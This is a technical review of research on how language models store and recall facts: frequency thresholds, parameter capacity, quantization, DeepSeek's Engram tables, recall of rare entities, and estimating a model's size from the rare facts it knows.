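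The formula predicts how the required frequency falls as models grow. To test it, the team divided 10,000 biographies into 100 groups that appeared at different frequencies. Together, the biographies made up 1% of the training text. The lowest frequency at which a model learned 80% of the details fell with model size M in proportion to 1/M^1.15, compared with a predicted 1/M^1.28. By the measured rule, a model ten times larger can learn facts about 14 times rarer. Released models follow a similar pattern on PopQA, a set of 14,000 questions about entities whose Wikipedia page views are known. Within the Llama-2, Qwen-2.5 and Gemma-2 families, larger models reached 60% accuracy on less popular entities, although the rate of improvement differed between families.

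Real knowledge sources such as Wikipedia contain facts that vary in frequency and difficulty, each with its own threshold, so a model's knowledge of the whole source should grow gradually rather than in clean jumps. But the theory still implies that a model may not learn a particular fact at all if the training text mentions it too rarely for the model's size.

One remedy, therefore, is to discard some of the facts so that each remaining one appears more often in the same share of the text. The 410-million-parameter model learned almost nothing from the full set of 1.28 million biographies, but its accuracy rose to 37% when Gu and colleagues discarded half of them. Accuracy was 40% when they kept 56% of the biographies and nearly zero when they kept 62.5%.

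Writing the facts more compactly also raises their frequency and doesn't require discarding any. The team took Wikipedia biographies of 275,000 real people and added lines containing only a name, a birth date and an occupation. When these lines amounted to 10% of the length of the original biographies, a model learned four times as many facts, and at 30% it learned 20 times as many.

### How facts displace one another

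Memorizing some facts also leaves a model less capacity for others. In *Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2024) trained models with up to 500 million parameters on real facts from a table of ten million companies and from Wikidata, the structured database that accompanies Wikipedia. When they trained a model on two kinds of facts at different frequencies, it memorized more of the frequent ones and fewer of the rare ones.

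The order of training had an even stronger effect. A model trained only on facts about books' authors memorized 76% of them. After further training on companies' longitudes, it could recall none of the author facts. When the order was reversed, the model lost the longitudes and memorized only 13% of the author facts. These experiments are harsher than pretraining because the second stage contained none of the facts from the first. Pretraining mixes its sources, so common facts recur. A rare fact may appear only near the start, and Lu and colleagues suggest that later text then largely overwrites it.

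In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) tracked the loss of a small model, with 44 million parameters excluding its embedding table, on synthetic biographies and found that it learned in three stages. The model first learned which values are common, such as which cities people tend to come from. Its loss then stayed flat for a long time, at the level of an ideal model that knows these overall statistics but nothing about any individual. It learned facts about particular people only in the third stage. The length of the flat stage was almost proportional to the number of people in the data.

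During the flat stage, the model was learning to use names. The model can recall Pietro Mennea's birthplace only if attention carries information from his name to the position where the model predicts the town. Until attention does this, the training algorithm can't trace a wrong prediction back to the name, so it spreads its corrections over irrelevant tokens. Zucchet and colleagues confirmed this by giving a new model the attention patterns of a fully trained one, which removed the flat stage.

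They conclude that exposures during the flat stage leave nothing lasting in the final model. Uneven data can shorten this stage, since a few very frequent people are enough for the model to learn how to use names. The stage was shortest when the nth most frequent person appeared in proportion to 1/n^a, with a between 0.6 and 0.8, which is less uneven than Zipf's law. But the unevenness slowed the third stage, because the least frequent people took longest to learn. The best results came from training on a small group first and then on everyone equally. Real text repeats a few facts often, which helps a model start recalling facts, but it gives the model few exposures to most of them.

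When the team then trained a finished model only on new people, its recall of the old ones collapsed within a few hundred steps, before the model had learned much about the new ones. Mixing in some of the old biographies reduced the damage but didn't prevent it. The attention patterns hardly changed during the collapse, so the model could still look up names, but it retrieved the wrong facts. A tiny network without attention showed the same behaviour. Zucchet and colleagues therefore trace the damage to the feed-forward layers, where many facts share the same parameters.

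### Seven billion parameters or a trillion

Allen-Zhu and Li consider 7 billion parameters enough to store the knowledge in the English Wikipedia and textbooks. Lu and colleagues estimate that memorizing Wikidata would take 1,000 billion parameters and 100 passes over every fact. The second figure is more than 140 times the first, although both estimates assume that storage grows in proportion to the number of parameters.

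Much of the difference comes from the amount of material to be stored. Lu and colleagues count 15 billion facts in Wikidata, while a model with 7 billion parameters can hold only 14 billion bits at the full rate of 2 bits per parameter. If an average fact carries ten bits, storing Wikidata takes 150 billion bits, or 75 billion parameters at that rate. If the model sees each fact only 100 times, the rate falls to about 1 bit per parameter and the requirement doubles to 150 billion parameters.

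Lu and colleagues also use a stricter measure. They define capacity as the largest number of facts of which a model can reproduce at least 95% exactly, so partial knowledge earns no credit. For a model of fixed size, they found that this capacity depends on the number of passes E over the data as

C = C* − a·exp(−b·E)

where C* is the final capacity and a and b are constants. It levelled off at about 1,000 passes, and with fewer than 35, models could hardly memorize any set of facts to this standard. An estimate based on 100 passes therefore describes training that is well short of complete.

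Redundant facts can also take up memory, although in principle only independent facts need to, as in Wang and colleagues' rule. Lu and colleagues trained a model both to name a company's legal representative and to name the company from the representative. It memorized about as little as when the two directions concerned different companies. The same happened when they added the difference between two companies' longitudes, which can be calculated from the longitudes themselves. Models did save space on closely related attributes of one company, such as its type and the code for that type. Wikidata may have many entries that a person could derive from others but that a model would store separately.

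The Wikidata estimate also extrapolates to a model 2,000 times larger than any that Lu and colleagues trained. The Wikipedia and Wikidata estimates are compatible, but neither predicts what a model will learn from ordinary pretraining, where some facts appear a million times and others once.

### Experts, loops and rounding

A model's design affects how much it stores less than its data does, at least when exposures are plentiful. With 1,000 exposures to each fact, Allen-Zhu and Li measured about 2 bits per parameter in GPT-2, LLaMA and Mistral designs. With 100 exposures, GPT-2 stored 1.3 times as much as the LLaMA and Mistral designs, because they use a more elaborate type of feed-forward layer that is harder to train. Removing the feed-forward layers altogether made no difference at 1,000 exposures but cut storage by a factor of more than 1.5 at 100. Design mostly affects how quickly a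 model learns a fact, so it matters most for rare facts.

Mixture-of-experts models can use most of their parameters to store facts. Allen-Zhu and Li replaced each feed-forward layer with 32 smaller blocks and sent each token through one, so a token used only 8.8% of the model's parameters. If only these active parameters stored facts, capacity would have been 11 times lower than in an ordinary model of the same total size. It was 1.3 times lower with 1,000 exposures to each fact and 1.5 times lower with 100. Total parameter count also predicts how much released mixture-of-experts models know.

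Looped models, by contrast, add computation but no parameters, because they pass their vectors through the same layers several times. The counting bound from the previous section applies to them unchanged, since it depends only on the number of parameters and the bits in each. Looping may help a model combine facts or learn them faster, but it cannot raise the maximum number of facts the model can store.

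Developers also change the number of bits available to each parameter. Quantization rounds a trained model's parameters to fewer possible values, so that the model needs less memory and runs on cheaper hardware. Allen-Zhu and Li rounded 16-bit parameters to 8 bits (256 values) and found that even full models lost practically no knowledge. With 4 bits (16 values), storage fell to 0.7 bits of knowledge per parameter. Since 4 bits could in principle hold 2 bits of knowledge, the loss comes from the rounding method, and Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that accounting for the rounding during training might avoid it.

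People who run models on their own computers usually download them in quantized form. Singh, Dadwhal and Vedak (2026), in *Saying, Not Knowing*, tested 27 such models, with 350 million to 14 billion parameters, on 429 rare English words. Each model had to use each word in sentences and, separately, define it. At about 2.6 bits per parameter, the models with fewer than 2 billion parameters gave 20–67% fewer correct definitions than before quantization. They could still use the words in sentences much more reliably than they could define them. Before quantization, one model with a billion parameters correctly defined a dirge as a mournful song. Afterwards, it denied that "dirge" was a recognised English word, yet wrote a sentence about taking a dirge through Europe.

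Most models with more than about 3 billion parameters kept their definitions. The Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters lost 67%, while the one with 7 billion lost 4%. The common 4-bit format did no measurable damage to any model of a billion parameters or more. This result looks milder than Allen-Zhu and Li's, but their models were filled to capacity with random facts, and the newer formats use more bits for the most sensitive parts of a model.

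Quantization reduced performance more on rare words than on common ones in all eight of the smallest models compared on both. This pattern doesn't always hold for facts about entities. Singh and colleagues cite experiments by Wu and others on models with 8 to 9 billion parameters, in which compression reduced accuracy by a larger proportion on questions about popular entities than on questions about obscure ones. The two studies differ in model size and in how they define "rare", so it is unclear whether quantization generally erases rare facts first.

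### Engram: a table for names and phrases

Ordinary models use several layers to work out which entity a name refers to. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026), from Peking University and the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduces Engram, which replaces part of this work with a table. The table's rows are lists of trained numbers for short sequences of tokens, like the vectors for single tokens at the start of a model.

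Suppose the model has just read "Pietro Mennea", split into the tokens Piet, ro, Men and nea. Engram first maps each token to a simplified version, so variants such as "Apple" and "apple" count as the same. It then takes the token sequences that end at "nea", which are "Men nea", "ro Men nea" and, in versions that go up to four tokens, the whole name.

A table with a separate row for every possible sequence would be impossibly large, so a hash function assigns each sequence a row number. The same sequence always gets the same row, but unrelated sequences sometimes share one. To limit the effect of these collisions, Engram uses eight hash functions for each sequence length, each with its own table. Two sequences that collide in one table are unlikely to collide in all eight. The model joins the fetched rows into one long vector, e.

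The rows depend only on the last few tokens, so they may not suit the context. "Men nea" might end some other name, or an unrelated sequence may share the row. Engram therefore compares the fetched vector with h, the model's current vector at that position, which already includes information from earlier text. It computes a gate between 0 and 1,

gate = σ( h̄ · k̄ / √d )

where k is a trained linear transformation of e, the bars mean that both vectors are scaled to a standard length, d is their dimension, and σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. A second transformation of e, multiplied by the gate, is the content that Engram adds to h (after a small smoothing step across neighbouring positions in the original design). If the fetched rows don't fit the context, the gate is close to zero and little changes.

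Cheng and colleagues compared a mixture-of-experts model with two Engram versions. All three were trained on the same 262 billion tokens and had 3.8 billion active parameters. In the first Engram version, they replaced some of the experts with the table, keeping the total size the same. In the second, they enlarged the table. MMLU consists of multiple-choice exam questions, TriviaQA of general knowledge questions, and BBH of reasoning problems.

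| | No table | With table, same total size | With larger table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 26.7 billion | 26.7 billion | 39.5 billion |
| Parameters in table | 0 | 5.7 billion | 18.5 billion |
| MMLU | 57.4 | 60.4 | 60.6 |
| TriviaQA | 48.8 | 50.7 | 51.8 |
| PopQA | 19.2 | 19.4 | 21.2 |
| BBH | 50.9 | 55.9 | 57.5 |

On PopQA, where many questions concern obscure entities, the table made almost no difference unless it increased the total number of parameters, as expected if storage depends mainly on the number of parameters, wherever they are. When the total stayed the same, the table's largest gain in these tests was in reasoning. Cheng and colleagues attribute this gain to layers no longer having to assemble names and phrases. The vectors at layer 5 of the Engram model most resembled those at about layer 12 of the model without a table.

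A table can't replace the rest of the network. At a fixed total size, models did best when the table got 20–25% of the parameters that are inactive for any given token and the experts got the rest. When the table's share was much larger, the model lost too much of its ability to process context.

DeepSeek has since used Engram in a large public model, V4.1-Flash. DeepSeek (2026) says the model has 552 billion parameters, of which 8 billion are active when it reads a token and 16 billion when it writes one. vLLM's *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash*, a guide to running the model, lists another 196 billion parameters in the Engram tables. At each of two layers, the model looks up sequences of two, three and four tokens, retrieving 24 rows of 256 numbers per position.

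In *Let the Gate Decide*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) set every row of these tables to zero, and the model's accuracy on PopQA dropped from 52.4% to 15.6%. Its answers were still well formed but factually wrong. In the question "Who is the author of *The Pianoplayers*?", the gate was 0.035 at the word "The" in the title and between 0.20 and 0.26 at the three tokens of "Pianoplayers". Across 4,000 questions, too, the gate was generally small for very common sequences and large for rare ones.

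Han, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *N-Gram Memories at Two Bits*, ran the same test and found a smaller drop on PopQA, from 44.2% to 20.9%. Chen and colleagues' higher starting score suggests that the two teams asked the questions differently. In Han and colleagues' tests, removing the tables also lowered the model's score from 88.2% to 82.2% on MMLU, but only from 96.4% to 95.8% on school mathematics problems.

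These drops show where V4.1-Flash stores many of its facts. They don't show that it stores more facts than a model of equal size without tables, because such a model would have stored some of the same facts in its experts. The comparison at equal size is a better test of that. In that comparison, tables raised the PopQA score by 0.2 points, although the models were much smaller than V4.1-Flash and trained on far less text.

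The main advantage of a table is that it can grow without needing much more computation or expensive memory. Only a few rows matter for each token, so enlarging the table adds almost no computation. The row numbers depend only on the text, so a computer can fetch the rows in advance from its ordinary memory, which is cheaper and more plentiful than the memory of the specialised chips that run the model. Cheng and colleagues kept a table with 100 billion parameters in ordinary memory and lost less than 3% of the model's speed. An expert is harder to fetch in advance because the model chooses it only during the computation.

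The whole table must still be available, since any sequence might come up next. In V4.1-Flash it takes 203 gigabytes, and Han and colleagues point out that moving it to ordinary memory shifts this storage requirement without reducing it. A table also doesn't remove the need for exposures, because training has to fill its rows from the same text.

Compression reduces the storage the tables need. Han and colleagues shrank them to 51 gigabytes, at about 2 bits per number, and accuracy on PopQA fell only from 44.2% to 43.7%. Chen and colleagues measured a loss of 3.9 points at roughly 1 bit per number. The loss was 1.5 points for the most popular quarter of entities and 6.2 points for the least popular quarter.

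## How recall falls as entities get rarer

The experiments with invented biographies suggest that a model trained on ordinary text will know common facts well and rare ones hardly at all. To check this on real questions, researchers need to know whether a model answers each question correctly and how often its training text contained the fact, though counting the occurrences is much harder than checking the answers.

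### Counting facts in training text

Kandpal and colleagues ran an entity linker over 2.1 terabytes of training text. An entity linker matches each name in a text to an entry in a database, so that "Dante" and "Alighieri" both count as the poet. It took about three weeks on a machine with 128 processor cores and produced, for each entity, a list of the documents that mention it. The researchers counted a document as relevant to the question of where Dante was born if it mentioned both Dante and Florence.

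The team checked relevant documents by hand and found that only a third contained enough information to answer the question. The counts are therefore better for ranking facts by frequency than for estimating how many times the model was exposed to each one.

Searching for an entity's name is simpler than labelling the text, but it also returns passages about other things with the same name. "Buffalo" can be a football team, a city or an animal. Gottesman and colleagues looked up 1,000 entities in Wikipedia, both through their labels and by string search, and had a language model judge whether each passage mentioned the right entity. Even when they took many passages per entity, more than 97% of those found through the labels were correct, compared with 84% of those found by searching for the full name. When the string search also included aliases and ignored capitalization, the figure fell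 to 27%.

Besides page views, researchers use the number of Wikidata statements that involve an entity as a proxy for its popularity. *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?* (He, He and colleagues, 2025) compared this number with how often the entity's names occur in Dolma, an 11-terabyte public collection used to train the OLMo models. Across the entities in a large subset of Wikidata, the correlation was only 0.29 on a logarithmic scale, and the rank correlation was 0.26. The true agreement may be somewhat better, because the Dolma counts are noisy too. They add up string matches for all of an entity's aliases, the kind of search that worked worst on Wikipedia.

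Counts from another collection of text are a much better substitute. Kandpal and colleagues counted the relevant documents for the same TriviaQA questions in five collections, and the rank correlations between collections ranged from 0.87 to 0.97. Facts that are rare in one collection are evidently rare in the others, so adding web text from a new source is unlikely to fill many of the gaps.

### From ten documents to ten thousand

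Much of the later research builds on Kandpal and colleagues' 2023 work with these counts. They tested two families of models whose training text is public, BLOOM (up to 176 billion parameters) and GPT-Neo (up to 20 billion). The largest BLOOM model correctly answered 25% of the TriviaQA questions that had about ten relevant documents and more than 55% of those that had about 10,000. On questions with more than 100,000 relevant documents, it was over four times as accurate as the smallest BLOOM model, which has 560 million parameters.

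Questions about rare entities don't seem to be harder in themselves, so difficulty probably doesn't explain the drop in accuracy. The team checked this with Natural Questions, a set of questions that people had typed into Google. Human annotators who answered them with the relevant Wikipedia text in front of them agreed with each other most often on the rarest facts. GPT-Neo models that received the right paragraph along with the question also did better on rare facts than on common ones. The team suspects that questions about rare entities tend to be simpler and that the Wikipedia articles about those entities are shorter. If so, rarity lowers accuracy by more than the measured drop.

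Accuracy also rises with the number of documents that mention just one of the two entities, but this is because famous entities appear together more often. Among questions whose two entities appeared together in fewer than five documents, neither entity's document count was related to accuracy. A model can therefore be trained on many documents about a famous person and still lack a fact about them that few documents contain.

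The best evidence that relevant documents cause higher accuracy comes from a retraining experiment. Researchers trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on C4, a 305-gigabyte collection of web pages. They grouped TriviaQA questions by how many relevant documents each had, took 100 from each group, deleted all the documents relevant to them and trained a second model on what remained. The second model did much worse on questions that had originally had many relevant documents. Both models did badly on questions that had few, so deleting those documents could lower accuracy only slightly.

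The deletions removed about 30% of the text, and the second model trained for 30% fewer steps, which made it slightly worse in general. This may explain some of the drop, but a slight general decline can hardly explain a large one. The experiment doesn't show the effect of removing only half of the relevant documents.

### A model with a quintillion parameters

On the rarest Natural Questions items, those with fewer than 100 relevant documents, BLOOM's accuracy rose almost linearly with the logarithm of its parameter count. Kandpal and colleagues extrapolated this trend and estimated that a model would need more than 10¹⁸ parameters to match human accuracy, over five million times as many as the largest BLOOM. (The introduction to their paper gives 10¹⁵.) Human accuracy is a demanding target here because the people could read the answer in the text, while the model had to rely on its parameters.

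A shortage of storage can't explain such a number, because at 2 bits per parameter this model could hold more than ten million times the 150 billion bits that Wikidata would take at ten bits per fact. The line only shows how one family of models, trained in one way, improved with size. Other models do better at the same size. In tests by Gottesman and colleagues, Pythia-1.4B answered 9.8% of Natural Questions correctly, while OLMo-2-1B, which is similar in size but was trained on far more text, answered 19.1%.

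Retrieval helped with rare facts using far fewer resources. Kandpal and colleagues used ordinary keyword search to add three Wikipedia paragraphs to each question. The GPT-Neo models became more accurate at every level of rarity and improved most on the rarest facts, where their accuracy was no longer especially low. Rarity still had a mild effect because the search found the right paragraph slightly less often for rare facts.

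### PopQA and what replaced page views

At about the same time, Mallen, Asai and colleagues created PopQA, whose questions mostly concern obscure facts. Each question asks for one attribute of one entity, such as a film's screenwriter. The dataset includes page views for subjects and answers, so researchers can plot accuracy against popularity without access to the training text. Mallen and colleagues found that models answered more accurately about popular subjects and that retrieval helped with unpopular ones. This suggested using popularity to decide when to search. They also found that larger models did little better on the least popular entities, whereas Kandpal and colleagues found that size helped considerably with rare facts.

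Gottesman and colleagues revisited PopQA, this time counting the passages in each model's training data that mentioned both the subject and the answer. They could do this because they trained twelve models, with 170 million to 1 billion parameters, only on their labelled Wikipedia text. For their largest model, this count tracked accuracy better than page views or the number of passages about either entity alone. It was also the best indicator for three models trained on much broader text, although the counts came only from Wikipedia.

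The table shows how much the results depend on the choice of questions. The right-hand column covers only questions whose subject and answer often appear together in Wikipedia.

| Model | All PopQA questions | Subject and answer often appear together |
|---|---|---|
| Gottesman and colleagues' model | 7.4% | 66% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 8.7% | 67% |
| OLMo-1B | 10.4% | 66% |
| OLMo-2-1B | 13.9% | 74% |
| SmolLM-1.7B | 14.9% | 73% |

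All five models know most of the frequently stated facts. OLMo-2-1B and SmolLM-1.7B score higher overall than the Wikipedia-only model mainly because they answer more questions about rare facts. Much larger models know more of the rare facts. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, with hundreds of times as many parameters, scored 44% and 52% in the two tests described in the previous section.

Among the Wikipedia-only models, increasing the size to 1 billion parameters improved accuracy on facts found in at least 100 passages but had little effect on rarer ones. This agrees with Mallen and colleagues' results but seems to conflict with the steady gains in BLOOM. Gu and colleagues' frequency threshold may explain the difference. If each increase in size lets a model learn only somewhat rarer facts, a model with 1 billion parameters may still be too small to learn the rarest ones, while the largest BLOOM model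 is 176 times that size.

The way a passage refers to an entity may matter too. Among facts found in more than 1,000 passages, those the model answered correctly had a larger share of passages that named both entities, instead of using "he" or "the 47th president". This can't explain failures on the rarest facts, because nearly all passages about them named both entities.

### The same fact from two directions

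Even an exact count of the passages that mention two entities together doesn't determine whether a model will recognise a fact linking them. He et al. found that OLMo-2-13B accepted that Diego Maradona has a sibling named Raul Maradona but not that Raul has a sibling named Diego. The two statements are equivalent, and any document that mentions both brothers counts equally towards each.

The team tested this systematically with the larger OLMo-2-32B. In one set of married couples, one partner's names occurred at least 100,000 times in Dolma and the other's fewer than 1,000 times. The model recognised 71% of these marriages when the question started with the famous partner, and 45% when it started with the obscure one. When both partners were famous, it recognised about 67% in either direction. The team suggests that famous entities more often come first in sentences, so the model gets more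 training on continuing from them.

The gap could also arise because the model is more inclined to say "yes" when a question begins with a famous name. The team asked each question with up to 36 combinations of the two people's names and counted the fact as recognised if the model answered "yes" to any of them. All the facts were true, so only a test with false marriages could rule this explanation out.

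The effect of rarity also differs between kinds of facts. When asked whether two places share a border, the model recognised 15% of true cases if the first place was common and the second very rare, and 67% if both were common. For marriages, the figures were 71% and 67%, so rarity did not reduce recognition. A celebrity's obscure spouse presumably appears in text mostly because of the marriage, whereas a small district can appear for many reasons besides its borders.

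### Predicting recall from the training text

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Scaling*, turned this idea into a formula. They count the documents that contain a fact's subject s, its answer o, or both, and divide each count by the total number of documents to get P(s), P(o) and P(s, o). They then compute

I = P(s, o) · log₂( P(s, o) / (P(s) · P(o)) )

The fraction compares how often the two entities appear together with how often they would do so by chance. It is large when they rarely appear apart. The team takes the logarithm of I, rescales it to a number between 0 and 1, which they call MI, and adjusts it for a model with Φ parameters:

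SMI = MI^(1 + 1/log₂ Φ)

They tested the formula on 12,671 facts and 24 models, most of them several years old, with 14 million to 176 billion parameters. Each model completed 20 wordings of each fact, 20 times per wording. For Pythia-12B, SMI explained 86% of the variation in accuracy, while the logarithm of the number of shared documents explained 60%. Among the rarest fifth of facts, the figures were 76% and 5%.

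These percentages apply to averages over groups of facts with similar scores. Errors for individual facts are still large. For Pythia-12B, the root-mean-square error was about 27 percentage points with SMI and 30 with the simple count. The formula can therefore predict roughly what share of a large group of facts a model will recall, but it is not much better than counting at predicting whether the model will recall a particular fact.

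Model size contributes almost nothing to the formula. The exponent is 1.042 for a model with 14 million parameters and 1.027 for one with 176 billion. The team fitted a separate line to each model's results, and these lines account for most of the accuracy difference between large and small models. Predicting a new model's accuracy would require knowing its line in advance.

Two of the team's examples show both the appeal of the idea and a difficulty in testing it.

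| Fact | Documents with subject | Documents with both | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Csepel SC has its headquarters in Budapest | 398 | 172 | 66% |
| Paris is located in Europe | 20.9 million | 3.8 million | 4% |

Jiang and colleagues attribute the difference to specificity. Budapest appears in 43% of the documents about the sports club Csepel SC, while Europe appears in only 18% of those about Paris. But Csepel is a district of Budapest, so a model could infer the club's location from its name. The team also notes that the model is more likely to continue "Paris is located in" with "France", which is also correct, but the scoring accepts only "Europe".

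Reference answers that are too narrow or wrong can thus make a test miss a fact that a model has stored. Errors like the one about Paris probably affect common entities more, because there are more true ways to complete a sentence about them. If so, they would make the drop in recall for rare entities look smaller than it is.

Measured recall also depends on how a question is worded. One of the team's own models, with 13 billion parameters, gave the right birthplace 19% of the time after "[name]'s birth took place in" and 26% after "[name] was born in". The fitted lines for four large models reached only 53–63% accuracy even at the highest possible SMI. The team interprets this as a limit on what pretraining alone can achieve, but acknowledges that some of the 20 wordings were unusual, which made them harder for the models.

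### When precision doesn't fall

All these tests check for facts that someone chose in advance. *Beyond Questions* (Giordano and Razniewski, 2026) instead asked models to list everything they knew about an entity as short statements, then compared each list with the entity's Wikipedia article and up to 20 web documents. Precision is the share of the model's statements that these texts support, and coverage is the share of the facts in the texts that the model's list contains. (The paper calls coverage "recall", which has a different meaning in this report.)

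In June 2026 they tested three models on 600 entities, divided into three groups by number of Wikidata statements.

| Model and measure | Fewer than 20 statements | 20–49 | 50 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, precision | 69% | 64% | 62% |
| GPT-5.4, coverage | 34% | 34% | 47% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, precision | 37% | 43% | 48% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, coverage | 35% | 37% | 47% |
| Llama 4 Scout, precision | 46% | 43% | 43% |
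| Llama 4 Scout, coverage | 9% | 9% | 9% |

DeepSeek V3.2 covered fewer facts about less popular entities and was less precise about them, as the earlier studies would predict. GPT-5.4 also covered fewer facts about these entities, but its precision was higher than for popular ones. Each precision figure is based on a sample of 500 statements, so chance alone could produce a difference of about six percentage points between two groups. GPT-5.4's seven-point difference is only just larger than this, while DeepSeek's 11-point difference is less likely to be due to chance.

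The instructions may explain part of GPT-5.4's result. They called for 50 to 100 facts or more for very popular entities but perhaps only five or ten for less popular ones. A longer list is likely to include facts the model is less sure of. In a separate test, Giordano and Razniewski varied the number of facts they asked for, and GPT-5.4's precision fell from 66% with the shortest lists to 52–55% with longer ones. List length can't be the whole explanation, though, because DeepSeek's precision rose with popularity under the same instructions.

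The models also differ in how readily they abstain. They were supposed to return an empty list for any entity they didn't know. When asked about 100 invented entities, such as the "Valdora Strait", GPT-5.4 made up statements about 22, DeepSeek about 43 and Llama about 91. If GPT-5.4 also returns empty lists for real entities it hasn't learned about, its precision mainly reflects the obscure entities it has learned about, while guesses lower DeepSeek's precision. Llama wrote only about seven statements for each invented entity it described, compared with DeepSeek's 45. Lists that short may contain mostly basic facts, which would help explain why Llama's precision changed so little.

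The reference texts could also make precision on popular entities look too low. Across the 20 models in the main experiment, the references contradicted 7% of the statements and neither supported nor contradicted another 44%. Both groups counted against precision. On average, 20 web documents contained only 41% of the information found in 200 documents, so a true but minor detail about a famous entity may count as unsupported because it appears in a document outside the sample.

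Even the least popular entities were not very obscure, since every entity had at least ten Wikidata statements and a Wikipedia article of at least 2,000 characters. The number of statements is also a weak guide to how often training text mentions an entity. A fairer test of precision would group entities by how often they appear in a public training dataset and ask for lists of the same length about all of them.

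## What rare facts reveal about a model's size

Larger models recall rarer facts, so it should be possible to estimate a model's size from the rare facts it knows. This would be useful because companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't disclose the parameter counts of their leading models. Outsiders usually estimate them from a model's speed and price, but both also depend on the company's hardware and software, so the estimates are uncertain by more than a factor of two. Li designed a test that uses only the model's answers.

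A model has to store any fact it can't derive, and storing more facts takes more parameters. If each of the test's 1,400 answers carries ten bits, all of them would fit into 7,000 parameters at 2 bits per parameter. That minimum is so low that it reveals almost nothing about any real model's size, so the test can only work as a sample. A model that knows half of the obscure founding years in the test presumably knows about half of all equally obscure facts, but nobody knows how many of those exist. Li therefore gave the same questions to models of known size and used their scores for calibration.

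### Seven tiers of obscurity

GPT-5 wrote 401 of the questions. About 82% of its suggestions were easy, even when it was asked for obscure facts, because a model can't write questions about facts it doesn't know. Most of the harder questions therefore come from Wikidata (557) and from publication records of computer scientists (345). The questions about computer scientists require the researcher's subfield and one paper, system, institution or co-author, so that naming a popular subfield isn't enough for full marks. The remaining 97 questions are mostly handwritten.

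Li used six "landmark" models to sort the questions into seven tiers of 200. Each question belongs to the tier of the smallest landmark that answers it correctly, and tier 7 contains the questions that none of them can answer. Li discarded the roughly 15% of candidate questions that a smaller landmark got right and a larger one got wrong, assuming they were ambiguous. The last two columns show the scores of a leading model and a tiny one from the paper's July 2026 revision.

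| Tier | Landmark model | Example | GPT-5.5 | SmolLM2 (362 million parameters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Qwen 2.5 (0.5 billion) | Capital of Norway | 100% | 82% |
| 2 | Qwen 2.5 (7.6 billion) | Composer of the *Enigma Variations* | 100% | 54% |
| 3 | Qwen 3 (32 billion) | Founding year of Hunan Normal University | 99% | 13% |
| 4 | Qwen 3 (235 billion) | Subfield of the computer scientist Peter Druschel | 96% | 11% |
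| 5 | Kimi K2.5 (1 trillion) | Founding year of Eliot, Maine | 95% | 13% |
| 6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro (undisclosed) | Subfield of the computer scientist Jeffrey Helt | 67% | 8% |
| 7 | None | Country where Tadekho Hill is located | 20% | 18% |

The tiers depend on which questions these particular models answered correctly. The year of the Battle of Hastings is in tier 3, so the landmark with 7.6 billion parameters must have got it wrong. The method also inflates the landmarks' scores. Gemini 3.1 Pro scores 94% on tier 6, which consists of questions it had already answered correctly, so Li advises against estimating Gemini's size.

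Tier 7 scores are weak evidence of a model's size, since the small model SmolLM2 does nearly as well as GPT-5.5. SmolLM2 almost never declines to answer, so its score probably comes from lucky guesses. Errors in the reference answers can also make an easy question look impossibly hard. When Li corrected wrong answers taken from Wikidata, all the affected questions moved from tier 7 to tier 5.

### From a score to a size

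A model's overall accuracy A is the average of its seven tier scores. In the revised version, the best-fitting line through 93 open models, with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, is

A = 0.242 + 0.159 · log₁₀ N

where N is the number of parameters in billions. Each tenfold increase in size adds 15.9 percentage points, and size explains 91% of the variation in accuracy. To test the line, Li left out one model at a time and predicted its size from a line fitted to the others. The median error was a factor of 1.48, and 72% of the predictions were within a factor of two.

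The slope partly reflects how the test was built. By design, a model with half a billion parameters passes roughly one tier and a model with a trillion passes five. That difference of four tiers out of seven, or 57 points, spans 3.3 tenfold increases in size, so the design alone would give a slope of about 17 points per tenfold increase. But most of the models, which come from 19 developers, also lie close to one line, and the design didn't guarantee that.

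Smith and colleagues found a similar pattern with their own questions. Among 16 ordinary models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, recall rose in proportion to the logarithm of size, which explained 79% of the variation. Llama models consistently recalled more than their size predicted, while Gemma and Qwen models recalled less. A model's family therefore also affects its recall, presumably through its training data and methods. Li's 91% may also be somewhat high, because size explains only 81% of the variation in the same paper's larger set of 100 open models.

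To estimate the size of a closed model, Li solves the equation for N:

N = 10^((A − 0.242) / 0.159)

GPT-5.5 scored 82.6%, which gives an estimate of 10^3.67 billion, or about 4.7 trillion, parameters. Five points correspond to 70 of the 1,400 questions. A score five points lower would roughly halve the estimate to 2.3 trillion, and a score five points higher would roughly double it to nearly 10 trillion.

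For the largest models, the estimate also depends heavily on tier 6. GPT-5.5 answers nearly everything in the first five tiers correctly, which leaves it little room to score higher there, and tier 7 is mostly noise. No open model in the fit has more than 1.6 trillion parameters, so any estimate above that assumes that the fitted line continues beyond the data.

### How 9.7 trillion became 1.5 trillion

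The first version of the paper, from spring 2026, estimated that GPT-5.5 had 9.7 trillion parameters. The number spread quickly online, and two outside researchers re-ran the published code to check it. Under the paper's scoring, a correct answer earned one point, a refusal zero and a wrong answer minus one, so a model that guessed a lot could get a negative score on the hard tiers. The paper said these negative scores were kept, but the researchers found that the code replaced them with zero.

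This affects large models' estimates even though it mostly changes small models' scores. Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters, for example, answers 3% of tier 6 correctly and 91% wrongly, which comes to −88 points out of 100. Replacing this with zero lifts the lower end of the line and makes it flatter. On a flatter line, a given increase in accuracy corresponds to a larger increase in size, so the estimates for the best models grow. Without the floor at zero, the estimate for GPT-5.5 in its standard mode fell from 8.8 trillion to 1.9 trillion. (The 9.7 trillion was for the mode in which it reasons before answering.)

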